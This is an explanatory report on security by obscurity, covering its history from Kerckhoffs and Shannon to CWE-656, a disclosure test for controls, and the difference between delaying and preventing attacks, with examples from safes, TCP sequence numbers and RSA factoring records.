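# Security by obscurity: controls that delay attacks but do not prevent them

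## What is security by obscurity?

Security by obscurity, also called security through obscurity, is reliance on a protective measure that fails once attackers learn how it works. For example, a spare house key under the doormat keeps out only burglars who do not think to lift the mat. A good lock does not depend on this kind of secrecy, because a burglar who knows its maker and model and has taken apart an identical lock still lacks the key that opens this one.

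A control is any measure meant to stop, slow or detect an attack, such as a lock, a hiding place, a guard dog or a password prompt. Its mechanism is the way it works, such as an algorithm, a piece of code, a set of rules or a location. Every copy of a system usually shares the same mechanism. Instead of relying on a secret mechanism, a control can depend on a key, which is a short, randomly chosen secret that is easy to replace. In a lock, the pins and springs are the mechanism and the pattern of cuts is the key. If a lodger leaves with a copy of the key, the owner can change the cylinder without replacing the door.

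Hiding a house key under the doormat is security by obscurity because the only protection is the secrecy of the hiding place. Unsupervised Learning's *dead drops and security through obscurity*, an essay for security practitioners, explains that there is no separate secret, so anyone who knows the trick can defeat it.

### Two senses of the term

People use the term "security by obscurity" in two senses, and much of the argument about it comes from mixing them. Loosely, it means hiding anything at all, while strictly, it means relying on hiding as the main protection. From here on, this report uses the strict sense, which is the one critics have in mind.

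The loose sense is too broad to be a criticism. Gene Spafford, a Purdue University computer scientist who helped to popularise the slogan "no security through obscurity", counts even passwords as a form of obscurity in *Security Through Obscurity*, an essay on the site of CERIAS, the university's security research centre. He shows that obscurity in this sense often works. Hidden details raise the work factor, the effort an attacker must spend, and an attacker who has to probe for them may set off an alarm. Most software also contains flaws that attackers have not yet found, and its users are safer until they do. He objects only to the strict sense, in which vendors and operators depend on secrecy as their primary protection.

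Unsupervised Learning classes a control as security by obscurity if it hides the mechanism rather than the key. Its example is the dead drop, in which one spy leaves an item at an agreed spot in a large public place and another collects it later. Even if the CIA knows that the KGB uses dead drops in New York, it still has to search the whole city, because the secret location acts as the key. Whether a hidden location counts as obscurity or as a key therefore depends on how it was chosen. Thousands of households hide a spare door key under the mat, whereas a spot picked afresh from the whole of Central Park is close to a random choice. The protection shrinks with the area, as the essay acknowledges, so a dead drop in a small bedroom would offer little.

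Putting the secret in the key also lets a designer decide whether the risk of an adversary guessing it is acceptable. Ed Felten, commenting on Spafford's essay in September 2008, pointed out that a designer can calculate the odds of an adversary guessing a randomly chosen key, but nobody can calculate the odds of the adversary guessing which algorithm is in use.

### Kerckhoffs and the army's ciphers

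The idea is much older than the phrase. In January 1883 a French military journal published the first part of *La cryptographie militaire*, a survey of ciphers by the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs. This part set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle: a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

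Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the material part of the system, not the key. The material part was the tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices that a clerk needed to use the system. The French army of the time used a dictionary that replaced words and phrases with groups of figures or letters. With rare exceptions, only commanders-in-chief corresponded in cipher, and senior officers wanted to extend the practice to regimental commanders and the heads of columns and posts. Kerckhoffs saw that the need to keep the dictionary secret was an obstacle. Even without corrupt clerks, he wrote, if too many people held the book, the army would risk losing it in every engagement in which one of them took part. He cited a case from Napoleon's war in Spain, when a Spaniard stole Marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lérida.

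Kerckhoffs limited the claim to armies, which needed a method that could govern their correspondence indefinitely, among commanders who could not change their conventions whenever they liked. He thought a few people exchanging letters for a short while could get by with ingenious tricks. A secret mechanism protects less well the more widely it is distributed and the longer it is used.

Kerckhoffs's third requirement is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. It is as important as the second, though fewer people quote it. Gantmann and Akhawe complain in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the preface to a recent English reprint, that readers have reduced Kerckhoffs to "no security through obscurity" and often forgotten the clause about replacing keys. That clause matters because a secret that nobody can replace is not much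 better than a secret codebook. Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change keys essential, but also a deceptive advantage that an army would be wrong to count on through the accidents of a long campaign.

Petitcolas words Kerckhoffs's principle as an assumption that everything except the keys "should be considered public knowledge". On this reading, a designer must assume that the enemy knows the design, but need not publish it. That fits the second requirement as Kerckhoffs wrote it, which concerns what a system depends on. In a separate recommendation, he urged the war ministry to give up secret methods altogether and accept only a procedure that military schools could teach openly, cadets could describe to anyone, and neighbouring countries could copy.

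### Shannon's assumption

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, gave the assumption an exact form in 1949. Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, defined a secrecy system as a whole family of reversible operations, T₁, T₂ and so on up to Tₘ, each of which turns a message M into a cryptogram E. The key i picks out one of them:

E = TᵢM

Each key i has a known probability pᵢ of being the one in use. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning that the enemy knows all the operations and their probabilities, and lacks only the value of i for the key in use.

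The secrecy therefore comes entirely from the other operations the sender could have used. Shannon considered a family with only one operation. Such a system has no secrecy, because the enemy can apply the inverse operation and read the message. The doormat is a system of this kind, with one setting that never changes.

Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know which system they face. His first answer was that the definition already covers much of this ignorance. Suppose an interceptor cannot tell whether a message is in a substitution cipher (which swaps letters for other letters), a transposition cipher (which shuffles their order) or a Vigenère cipher (which switches between several alphabets). He can treat the type of cipher as an extra part of the key with three possible values. This adds little, since simple substitution alone has 26! keys, or roughly 4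 × 10²⁶. Even so, a large number of keys does not make a cipher strong. Shannon estimated that about thirty letters of intercepted English are enough to solve a simple substitution.

Shannon also argued that assuming the enemy knows the system in use is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that it is realistic in the long run, "since one must expect his system to be found out eventually". He applied this even to entirely new ciphers. Later writers shortened the assumption to "the enemy knows the system" and named it Shannon's maxim.

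Shannon's theory excludes methods that conceal that a message exists, such as invisible ink or hiding the message in an innocent letter. He considered these mainly a psychological problem.

### Open design in computer systems

The principle came to computing from military communications. In *On Distributed Communications*, a RAND Corporation memorandum on the security of a proposed communications network, Baran (1964) planned for spies inside the organisation keeping the secrets. He aimed to raise the price of stolen information to an excessive level. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) cited Baran in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, where they listed "open design" among eight principles for protecting information on shared computers. They argued that protection should depend on possession of specific keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, and never on potential attackers'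 ignorance of the design.

They gave three reasons:

- Many reviewers can examine an open mechanism without anyone worrying that the review itself will weaken the safeguards.
- A sceptical user can check that the system is adequate before trusting it.
- It is not realistic to keep a system secret once it has a wide distribution.

The last point is Kerckhoffs's argument about the codebook, applied to computer installations instead of regiments. The first two are about whether the mechanism is any good, and they would hold even if the secret never leaked.

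Saltzer and Schroeder did not treat any of their eight design principles as an absolute rule. They saw a violation as a sign of possible trouble that deserved careful review. They also noted that some people used to military security disagreed with them about open design. These people accepted that a mechanism should not depend on ignorance, but they wanted to keep the design secret because secrecy might make a break-in more expensive and raise the intruder's risk of detection. This position is compatible with Kerckhoffs's second requirement, but not with his advice to the ministry.

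Official practice has since moved some way towards openness. Smith (2012) reviewed the 1975 principles and counted open design among those that still thrive. His example was the Advanced Encryption Standard, a cipher that the US government chose through a process with published tests and analyses. The National Security Agency, which had resisted open designs for decades, was by then using the cipher to encrypt classified information.

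### Where the phrase came from

Nobody has established who coined "security through obscurity". The Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, gives two conflicting stories of its origin and cites no dated document for either.

One account places the phrase at MIT, among users of the Incompatible Timesharing System (ITS), an operating system with a relaxed attitude to security. They are supposed to have coined it in opposition to the people down the hall who worked on Multics, a rival system that emphasized security. On ITS the phrase was partly a joke about poor documentation and obscure commands. It also expressed the idea that by the time an outsider had worked out how to cause trouble, he felt part of the community and no longer wanted to. The glossary records one case of deliberate obscurity. The command that let a user patch the running system appeared on the screen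 as a different sequence of keys from the one typed. Anyone who copied the displayed sequence set a flag that blocked patching, even if he later got the command right. Saltzer drew up the first version of his design principles in 1974 to describe Multics, so if the story is true, the phrase and the open-design principle came from rival groups at MIT.

The other story traces the phrase to the Usenet newsgroup comp.sys.apollo, where customers were campaigning to make HP/Apollo fix security holes in its operating system. This is closer to the glossary's own definition, which describes vendors who leave known holes unfixed and undocumented and trust that nobody will find them. These vendors hide defects, while Kerckhoffs was writing about hidden designs, but both kinds of secrecy rely on an attacker's ignorance.

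The dated evidence comes later. Spafford recalls in his essay that talks in 1990 and a 1991 book, *Practical Unix Security*, written with Simson Garfinkel, helped spread the slogan, but he says he did not invent it. By April 1993, the phrase was a familiar name for systems that hide their cryptographic algorithms, and peter (1993) used it that way in *saltzer and schroeder on information protection*, a post to the cypherpunks mailing list. He reported that experts dismissed such systems, and cited Kerckhoffs and the open-design principle in support. The joke had become a technical criticism, and MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses now lists the practice as CWE-656.

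Most recently, some critics have applied the term to prompt-based controls on language models. Developers tell a model how to behave with a system prompt, which is text in ordinary prose placed before the user's messages. A prompt-based control is a security rule that exists only as an instruction in that prompt, such as a line telling a customer-service model never to disclose another customer's order.

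## How can you tell whether a control relies on obscurity?

The closest thing to an official definition of security by obscurity is *CWE-656*, "Reliance on Security Through Obscurity". It is an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue in which MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, numbers and names the kinds of mistake that lead to security flaws. Pascal Meunier of Purdue University submitted the entry in January 2008, and MITRE last revised it on 28 October 2026, in version 5.0 of the catalogue.

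### What CWE-656 covers

A product has this weakness if a protection mechanism's strength "depends heavily on its obscurity", so that "knowledge of its algorithms or key data is sufficient to defeat the mechanism". The word "heavily" means that a product can hide some details without having the weakness, provided it doesn't need to hide them. "Sufficient" is stricter, because knowledge alone has to be enough. If an attacker who has read the whole design still has to guess a long random number, knowledge of the design is not sufficient.

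MITRE advises designers to assume that motivated attackers can afford to reverse engineer a product, which means working out how it functions by examining it.

MITRE lists this weakness, CWE-656, under two broader headings, "Protection Mechanism Failure" and "Violation of Secure Design Principles" (CWE-657). *CWE-657* cites Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, which includes the principle of open design that CWE-656 violates. Several other weaknesses under CWE-657 also violate the paper's principles, such as running a program with more privileges than it needs or failing to check every request for access.

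In the same entry, MITRE also lists hard-coded passwords and cryptographic keys, which developers write into the program itself, as weaknesses that can follow from reliance on obscurity. It lists client-side authentication as a closely related weakness. *CWE-603* describes this as checking a user's identity in the software on the user's side but not on the server, so a modified copy of the software can skip the check. It is related to reliance on obscurity because developers who doubt that users can reverse engineer the software are more likely to think the check is safe there.

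MITRE accepts obscurity as a small part of defence in depth, which means using several controls so that the failure of one does not expose the system. Like Spafford, MITRE objects to obscurity only as the primary means of protection, which it calls a significant risk. GCVE's *Reliance on Security Through Obscurity*, a page in a vulnerability database, has an older copy of MITRE's entry that includes this allowance in the description. MITRE moved the allowance to the list of mitigations in the October 2026 revision.

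MITRE also warns analysts to be careful about applying the CWE-656 label to real flaws. An analyst who records a flaw in a product attaches a CWE number to identify the root cause. MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* advises using a broad entry such as CWE-656 only if no more specific one is accurate. MITRE permits the use of CWE-656 after a careful review of the original mistake, because it has no entries of the preferred, more specific level directly beneath it. An analyst who finds a password written into a program should therefore normally record a hard-coded password, even if the developer put it there believing that nobody would look. As a result, the number of flaws labeled CWE-656 probably understates how often products rely on obscurity.

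### The disclosure test

The definition still leaves an analyst to judge how heavy "heavily" is. The disclosure test is a more direct way to decide: would the control still hold if someone published everything about it except its keys? This is Kerckhoffs's principle in the form of a question. It takes six steps to apply:

1. Choose one control and say which attackers it should stop. A product may contain several controls, and the answer can differ between them.
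2. List everything those attackers must not know if the control is to work.
3. Pick out the keys, meaning only the secrets that are random and easy to replace.
4. Suppose that the attackers have everything else on the list, such as the source code, the configuration, the location of files or the text of a system prompt.
5. Work out what they still need. If they need nothing more, the control relied on obscurity. If they still have to find a key, the control is as strong as the key is hard to guess.
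6. If the control fails, check what else protects the same thing. Obscurity in front of a control that passes is an extra layer, of the kind MITRE allows.

A control can pass the test and still be weak. Saltzer and Schroeder calculated that there are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible four-letter passwords. They thought this might be adequate against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million passwords a second can try them all in less than half a second. The key is too short, so the remedy is a longer password rather than a hidden login program.

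### Is every secret obscurity?

A common objection is that the test is circular, because a password is also something the attacker does not know. Matthew Priestley, a Microsoft employee, made this case at length in *Obscurity as Security*, published on the technology news site Slashdot in August 1999. He argued that strong security concentrates obscurity in passwords and keys rather than eliminating it. Cryptographers talk of carrying all the security in the key, and he suggested that they should talk of carrying all the obscurity there.

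Priestley's best example is a list of bank passwords hidden in a few unused bytes of a hard drive. If the list could be in any of 2ⁿ places, an attacker may have to check them all, just as someone trying to break a cipher with an n-bit key may have to try all 2ⁿ keys. Priestley asked whether the only difference was that n is larger for the cipher, in which case hiding the list on a large enough drive would be as secure as encrypting it.

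He is right that both are searches. If the owner picks the position at random and assumes that attackers know the trick, the position is a key, like the location of a spy's dead drop. But the size of the drive matters more than the joke suggests. A one-terabyte drive has about 2⁴⁰ positions, and a program that reads 500 megabytes a second can check them all in about half an hour. To provide 2⁸⁰ positions, the owner would need more than a trillion such drives. Lengthening a cipher key from 40 bits to 80 takes only five more bytes, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to search.

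Because keys are random, a designer can also estimate how much time and money a search for the key would take. In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) estimated that one processor of a Cray supercomputer would need more than 400 billion years to try every key of a US government cipher with an 80-bit key, and that a speculative special-purpose machine costing $1.2 billion might do it in one year. As Felten pointed out, nobody can make such an estimate for a secret design.

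More people usually have access to a secret mechanism than to a password or key, too. Often only one person needs to know a password, and two people can share the key to their correspondence. But every customer has a copy of a product's mechanism, and so do the people who design, test and repair it. A mechanism is also harder to replace, because someone has to design a new one and get it into every copy, while a password's owner can change it in a minute or so.

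The damage from a leak also differs, as Priestley pointed out. A cracked password gives access only to what it protects, not to other systems that run the same login program, unless the owner reused the password there. *Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes the same argument for keys in general. People can easily use different keys at different times and places, so the effect of losing one stays local, but they cannot easily vary their algorithms.

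These differences are matters of degree. Many people know a password that a whole office shares, and changing it inconveniences all of them. The route of a troopship is harder to classify. Princeton CITP compares it to an algorithm that a navy has to keep secret, because nobody can encrypt a ship and beam it across the ocean. By these measures, though, a route is arguably closer to a key with few possible values, because a navy can choose a new route for each voyage and a leaked route endangers only that voyage.

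### The words "or key data"

The phrase "key data" in MITRE's definition fits poorly with the distinction between keys and mechanisms. Knowing the key data is enough to defeat any cipher or password check, so the definition, read literally, might seem to cover every product that uses encryption. MITRE cannot intend this, since the same entry recommends publicly vetted methods of encryption and authentication.

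A narrower reading fits the rest of the entry better. MITRE's examples of real flaws include cryptographic keys stored inside programs, and scrambled usernames and passwords in a script that runs on the user's machine. Such a value may be long and random, but anyone with a copy of the program can extract it, and the maker has to update every copy to replace it. In the disclosure test, it therefore counts as published, and the control then fails. "Key" may also mean "important" here. MITRE kept the words in the October 2026 revision without explaining them.

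The narrow reading does not fit the entry's one worked example, the starting numbers of internet connections. These numbers are not stored in any program, and they change with each connection.

### Borderline cases

The table applies the test to that example and to several others that people argue about.

| Control | What is secret | What an attacker needs once the rest is public | Does it rely on obscurity? |
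|---|---|---|---|
| Password | The user's own password | The password | No, though a short one is weak |
| Long random link | At least 120 random bits in the web address | The link | No |
| Guessable link | A web address that ends in a serial number | Nothing, because the attacker can count through the numbers | Yes |
| Service on an unusual port | One port number out of 64,512 | A quick automated scan | Yes, if nothing else protects the service |
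| TCP initial sequence numbers from a simple counter | The rule and the current count | One ordinary connection to read the count | Yes |
| TCP initial sequence numbers made with a key | A secret number on each machine | The key, or a view of the traffic | No, but an eavesdropper can defeat it |
| Randomised memory addresses | Positions chosen when a program starts | A lucky guess or a leaked address | No, though the range may be small |
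| Classified cipher designed as if it were public | The key, and also the design | The key | No, as far as reading messages is concerned |

Both kinds of link give access to anyone who has the address, without a login. Tennison's *Good Practices for Capability URLs*, guidance for web developers from the standards body W3C, recommends a random value of 120 bits or more and warns that anyone can scan through addresses numbered in sequence. Random addresses can still leak, because browsers keep them in their history, servers write them to logs, and a page may pass its own address to other sites. An owner who cancels a leaked link also shuts out everyone else who was using it, unless each person had a separate one. Link-shortening services can also replace a long random address with a short one that strangers can guess. The disclosure test does not detect these problems because it is based on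 the assumption that the key, here the random address, stays secret.

A port is a number that directs network traffic to a particular program on a computer. Priestley called running a web server on an unusual port perhaps the classic example of misguided obscurity, since an attacker can automate the search through all 64,512 unreserved ports. Administrators often pick a memorable number rather than a random one. A randomly chosen port would strictly be a key, but it has fewer possible values than a four-letter password, and nobody can lengthen it. If the service also requires a good password, the unusual port does no harm as an extra layer.

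The starting numbers in MITRE's example belong to TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic. When two computers open a connection, each picks an initial sequence number that the other has to acknowledge. These numbers were originally meant to stop a computer from accepting data left over from an earlier connection. They became a security control because some computers trusted others by their network address alone, and an impostor who could not see the replies had to guess the target's number.

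*Defending against Sequence Number Attacks* (Gont and Bellovin, 2012) describes how easily an attacker could guess the initial sequence number of a TCP connection. Many systems increased the number by one fixed amount every second and by another for each new connection. An attacker could open an ordinary connection to read the current number, then pose as a trusted machine and acknowledge the next number without seeing it. If the guess was right, the attacker could run commands on the target. Morris described this attack in 1985. Anyone who knew how the number increased could carry out the attack, so the control relied on obscurity.

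The repair was to add a key:

ISN = M + F(local address, local port, remote address, remote port, secret key)

ISN is the initial sequence number, M is a timer that ticks every four microseconds, and F is a function that outsiders cannot compute without the key. Gont and Bellovin expect attackers to know which function a machine uses. They consider a 128-bit key adequate and suggest changing it from time to time, for example when the machine restarts. This version passes the test against attackers who cannot see the traffic. An eavesdropper can read the number directly, so Gont and Bellovin call good sequence numbers a palliative at best and no replacement for cryptographic authentication.

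One MITRE example covers two failures, in which an attacker either predicts a number or overhears it. Only the use of predictable numbers is security by obscurity in the strict sense, because overhearing a number exposes a secret value rather than a mechanism. Overhearing fits the definition only if "key data" is read in its widest sense.

Randomised memory addresses work similarly. Each time a program starts, the operating system loads parts of it at random positions, so an attacker who exploits a bug does not know where to find the code he wants to run. The method is public, and the positions serve as a temporary key. A second bug that reveals one address may let the attacker work out enough of the others to defeat the control until the program restarts.

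The classified cipher is SKIPJACK, the same one for which Brickell and colleagues estimated the cost of finding an 80-bit key. The National Security Agency designed it for devices that would protect private communications but let the police decrypt them with legal authority. The government kept the design secret but invited outside experts to inspect it and report publicly. Brickell and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the algorithm, which amounts to the disclosure test. They found no attack faster than trying every key and concluded that the cipher's strength did not depend on secrecy. However, they did not have time for a full evaluation and relied heavily on the agency's own.

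Other researchers could check this conclusion once the government published the design on 24 June 1998. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) reported their first week of work in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*. Their main result was an attack on a variant of the cipher. Publication had not led to an immediate break of the cipher itself, although one week is a short trial.

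The government also kept the algorithm secret to protect design techniques that it used in ciphers for classified information, and to preserve police access to messages. Each device sent a special field with the encrypted message, from which officials could recover the key to that conversation. Anyone who knew the algorithm could have built a device that communicated with the official ones but did not send a working field. Guaranteed police access therefore depended on hiding the design, although the secrecy of messages did not.

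## What is the difference between delaying an attack and preventing it?

A control prevents an attack if the attackers it has to stop lack the time and money to get through. If they can get through by working at it for long enough, the control only delays the attack. Whether a control prevents or delays an attack therefore depends partly on who is attacking. A garden gate keeps a toddler off the road but delays a burglar by only a few seconds. The disclosure test does not measure this difference, since even a four-letter password passes it despite being easy to guess.

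### Work factor

Saltzer and Schroeder took the idea of a work factor from analysts of physical security. A designer estimates what it would cost to get round a mechanism and compares that with the resources of a likely attacker. When the attack is a search, the estimate is simple:

longest search time = number of possible values ÷ guesses per second

Someone who types a guess every ten seconds would need about 53 days without a break to try all 456,976 four-letter passwords, while a fast computer can try them all in under half a second. On average, an attacker finds the password in about half the time it takes to try them all.

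An attacker can find a hidden port or a cryptographic key by searching for a number. A service can listen on any one of 65,535 ports, each identified by a 16-bit number, so an attacker who probes a thousand a second finds it in 66 seconds at most. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. Trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10¹⁹ years, several hundred million times the age of the universe. The search for the key is so much larger that people reasonably call the result prevention.

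Saltzer and Schroeder warned that many controls do not allow this kind of calculation. For example, a processor can check every memory request that a program makes and refuse any outside the program's own range. Guessing cannot defeat this check, so an attacker has to wait for the hardware to fail or look for a mistake in how it was built. Nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take, so the work factor is unknown rather than infinite. In every penetration exercise that Saltzer and Schroeder knew of on general-purpose systems, users had written programs that obtained information they had no right to see. They warned that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can produce false confidence in the system as a whole.

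### What prevention assumes

Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorised use a negative requirement. Proving that a system meets it would mean showing that the designers had anticipated every possible threat. In practice, a claim of prevention depends on assumptions. A 128-bit key keeps a message private if its owner chose it at random and has not leaked it, if no software bug exposes it, and if nobody has found a faster attack than trying every key.

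When a mechanism is public, researchers can openly test the last assumption. One example is RSA, a widely used encryption method designed in 1977. A user multiplies two large secret prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can encrypt a message with the product, but decrypting it requires the two primes. An attacker who can factor the product, meaning recover the primes from it, can therefore derive the private key.

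The company RSA Security began publishing such products as challenges in 1991, and two of them were factored in September 2026. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored one of 862 bits. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one of 896 bits on 19 September with help from the company's Claude model, as he records in *RSA-896* (2026). Some of the numbers are named for their length in bits and others for their length in decimal digits, so the 862-bit number, which has 260 digits, is called RSA-260 (*New RSA number factored*). In *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Ivezic (2026) noted that ordinary computers still could not factor 2,048-bit RSA keys.

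*Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks the records, lists the computing time for each:

| Number | Length | Factored | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-240 | 795 bits | December 2019 | About 900 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | February 2020 | About 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | September 2026 | About 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | September 2026 | About 30 GPU-years |

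A core-year is a year's work by one core of an ordinary processor. A GPU is a chip that does many calculations at once, so the two units are not comparable. Within each pair, though, about 34 extra bits doubled or tripled the work. This roughly matches the estimate of Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250. He told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take about three times as much work. Lu estimated that his own computation would have cost about $400,000 at market prices, although he ran it on spare machines.

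These figures can be extended to longer keys because the best published method of factoring has a known rate of growth. For a large number N, the work grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, *Is RSA broken?* estimates that a 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, which a company with a large cluster could manage. A 2,048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much, or a trillion GPU-years. According to the site, this is an order-of-magnitude extrapolation that leaves out bottlenecks such as memory. Even so, it shows why RSA keys are so long. Each extra bit on a cipher key doubles the search, but the 1,152 extra bits between RSA-896 and a 2,048-bit key add only about 35 doublings.

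Users can lengthen their keys as attacks improve. *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, 2026) describes factoring 512-bit keys on a desktop computer. They belonged to a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites, which a Netscape browser of March 1999 trusted. Researchers factored a 512-bit challenge number later that year, and Netscape removed the authority's keys in 2002. By the time McPherrin factored them, websites had long since stopped using even 1,024-bit keys and needed at least 2,048 bits. Nadia Heninger, another member of the RSA-250 team, told SciTechDaily that researchers need regular factoring records to keep recommended key sizes up to date.

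A longer key restores the margin only if nobody finds a much better attack. In September, Ferreira (2026) reported in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* that a new attack on the plainest form of RSA needs less computing power, though it is not yet very practical. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits and more remained secure.

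That changed in December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other main family of public-key methods. The two companies and the US government advised a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and did not suggest longer keys for the old methods.

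Longer keys may also help some of the new methods less than cryptographers expected. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, reviewed a separate quantum attack on the lattice mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack needs far too many resources to use at present, but that scaling up these standards would add quantum security much more slowly than people had believed. CIRG recommends building systems so that their owners can replace a whole method quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, likewise treats this ability as the real measure of readiness. A public mechanism can therefore fail too, and replacing it takes far more work than changing a key.

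### Paying once or paying for every target

A total work factor does not show how the cost falls on each attack. The discovery cost is the one-time effort of learning how a hidden mechanism works, and after that attackers pay only for carrying out each attack. If discovery costs D, each attack costs c and there are N targets, the average cost per target is

D/N + c

Suppose a company sells a million burglar alarms that anyone can switch off by pressing an undocumented sequence of buttons. A gang spends $100,000 taking one apart to find the sequence, then a dollar's worth of time using it at each house. Attacking one house costs $100,001, but attacking all million costs an average of $1.10 per house, of which discovery accounts for $0.10. A second gang that reads the sequence on a website spends only the $1 per house.

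If every alarm instead had its own random code that cost $1,000 to find, the gang would have to spend $1,000 at each house, or a billion dollars for a million houses. Replacing a secret mechanism with separate keys moves most of the attacker's cost from D, which attackers can share, to c, which they mostly cannot.

Factoring RSA keys takes some work that is done once and some that must be repeated for each key. In *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Eisele (2026) recounts that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and the factoring run then took ten days. Weis would not need to adapt the software again for another 896-bit key, but factoring it would still take roughly 30 GPU-years. Someone who attacks many keys at once can, however, share part of the per-key work between them.

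The formula also shows when a discovery cost might deter attackers. If each successful attack is worth g, the campaign is profitable only when N(g − c) is greater than D. With a gain of $5 per house, the gang needs more than 25,000 houses to recover its $100,000. Hiding the mechanism therefore protects a one-off system better than a mass-market product, provided that the one system is not worth $100,000 by itself. The legal scholar Peter Swire also uses the number of times attackers can repeat an attack as one condition for judging whether secrecy helps. The calculation's weak point is that defenders usually learn D only afterwards, from how long the secret lasted.

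### Trying until something gets through

Other controls have no secret to find but fail now and then. Suppose a mail filter stops 99% of malicious attachments, and each attachment has an independent 1% chance of getting through. If p is the chance that one try succeeds, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a filter misses 1% of attack messages and each try is independent, an attacker who makes 300 tries has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. The chance passes 50% at 69 tries. At one message a second, 300 tries take five minutes, so the filter will probably delay a persistent attacker by less than that.

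A better filter increases the delay only in proportion to the improvement. If p falls by a factor of ten, to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 3,000 tries for the same 95% chance, ten times as many as before. Adding ten bits to a cipher key, by contrast, multiplies the number of keys to search by 1,024.

Limiting the number of tries is more effective. If the mail system blocks a sender after three malicious attachments, the chance that one of them gets through is only about 3%. But this works only if the attacker cannot come back under another name.

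Real tries are rarely independent, and this can help either side. A filter with fixed rules blocks the same message every time, so an attacker has to vary it. But once a version gets through, it will keep getting through, including at other companies that use the same filter with the same rules, so the attacker only has to make the 300 tries once. If the filter instead fails at random, the attacker needs about 100 tries on average for each success at every company.

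### Delay without secrecy

The random filter delays attackers even if they know exactly how it works. Delay and obscurity are different properties, and a control can have either without the other.

Safes are a clear example of delay without secrecy. UL, an American testing company, rates burglary-resistant safes by how long they hold out against skilled testers with tools. A TL-15 rating means 15 minutes of working time, and a TL-30 rating means 30. Neither rating implies that the safe cannot be opened. The rating is on a label that a burglar can read, but he learns from it only roughly how long he will need.

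A rate limit delays password guessing. If a login page allows ten guesses an hour for each account, trying all 456,976 four-letter passwords on one account takes a little over five years. The owner can publish the limit without shortening that time. But an attacker with a list of a million accounts can make ten guesses on each within an hour, and should expect to get into about 22 of them even if every user chose a password at random. An attacker who steals the stored passwords can test guesses on his own computer, where the limit does not apply.

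Hiding something, by contrast, delays only people who don't know where it is. A stranger might take 20 minutes to find a compartment behind a bookcase, but the carpenter who built it, and anyone he has told, can go straight to it. Breaking into a TL-15 safe would still take the carpenter about 15 minutes.

One reader of Spafford's essay defended obfuscation, the practice of making program code hard to read, by comparing it to encryption. He wrote that both are delaying tactics that attackers can defeat, and that a long enough delay wins time to "change the game again". He is right that both impose work, but attackers can share what they learn about the code. His defence holds only if the developer changes the code faster than attackers can work it out.

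### When is delay enough?

Winn Schwartau, an American security writer, gave a rule for this in his 1999 book *Time Based Security*. A control that only delays is good enough if

protection time > detection time + reaction time

Protection time is how long the control holds. Detection time is how long the defenders take to notice the attack, and reaction time is how long they then take to stop it.

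Suppose a jeweller has a TL-30 safe that holds for 30 minutes, a sensor that detects drilling within one minute, and guards who arrive 12 minutes after the alarm. The guards arrive within 13 minutes, at least 17 minutes before the burglar can open the safe. If the burglar first disables the sensor and the next patrol is two hours away, detection and response take 132 minutes. The safe still holds for 30 minutes, so the burglar has 102 minutes with the jewels before the guards arrive. Protecting the sensor would be cheaper than buying a thicker door.

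If the jeweller relies on the hidden compartment instead, the result of applying the rule depends on the attacker. The jewels are safe from a stranger, because 20 minutes is more than 13, but the protection time against the carpenter is nearly zero. The jeweller has to use the shortest time that any likely attacker would need, which is often very short for a hidden mechanism.

The rule is also harder to apply to computers than to safes, because computer break-ins are harder to detect. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed a related idea, compromise recording, which means making sure the owner finds out about a theft even if nothing stopped it. Their example is a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can easily get at the papers but has to wreck the cabinet, so the next user will know. A computer break-in usually does no physical damage, and a clever attacker can erase the records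 of it, so there is no dependable detection time to use in working out how much protection time is enough.

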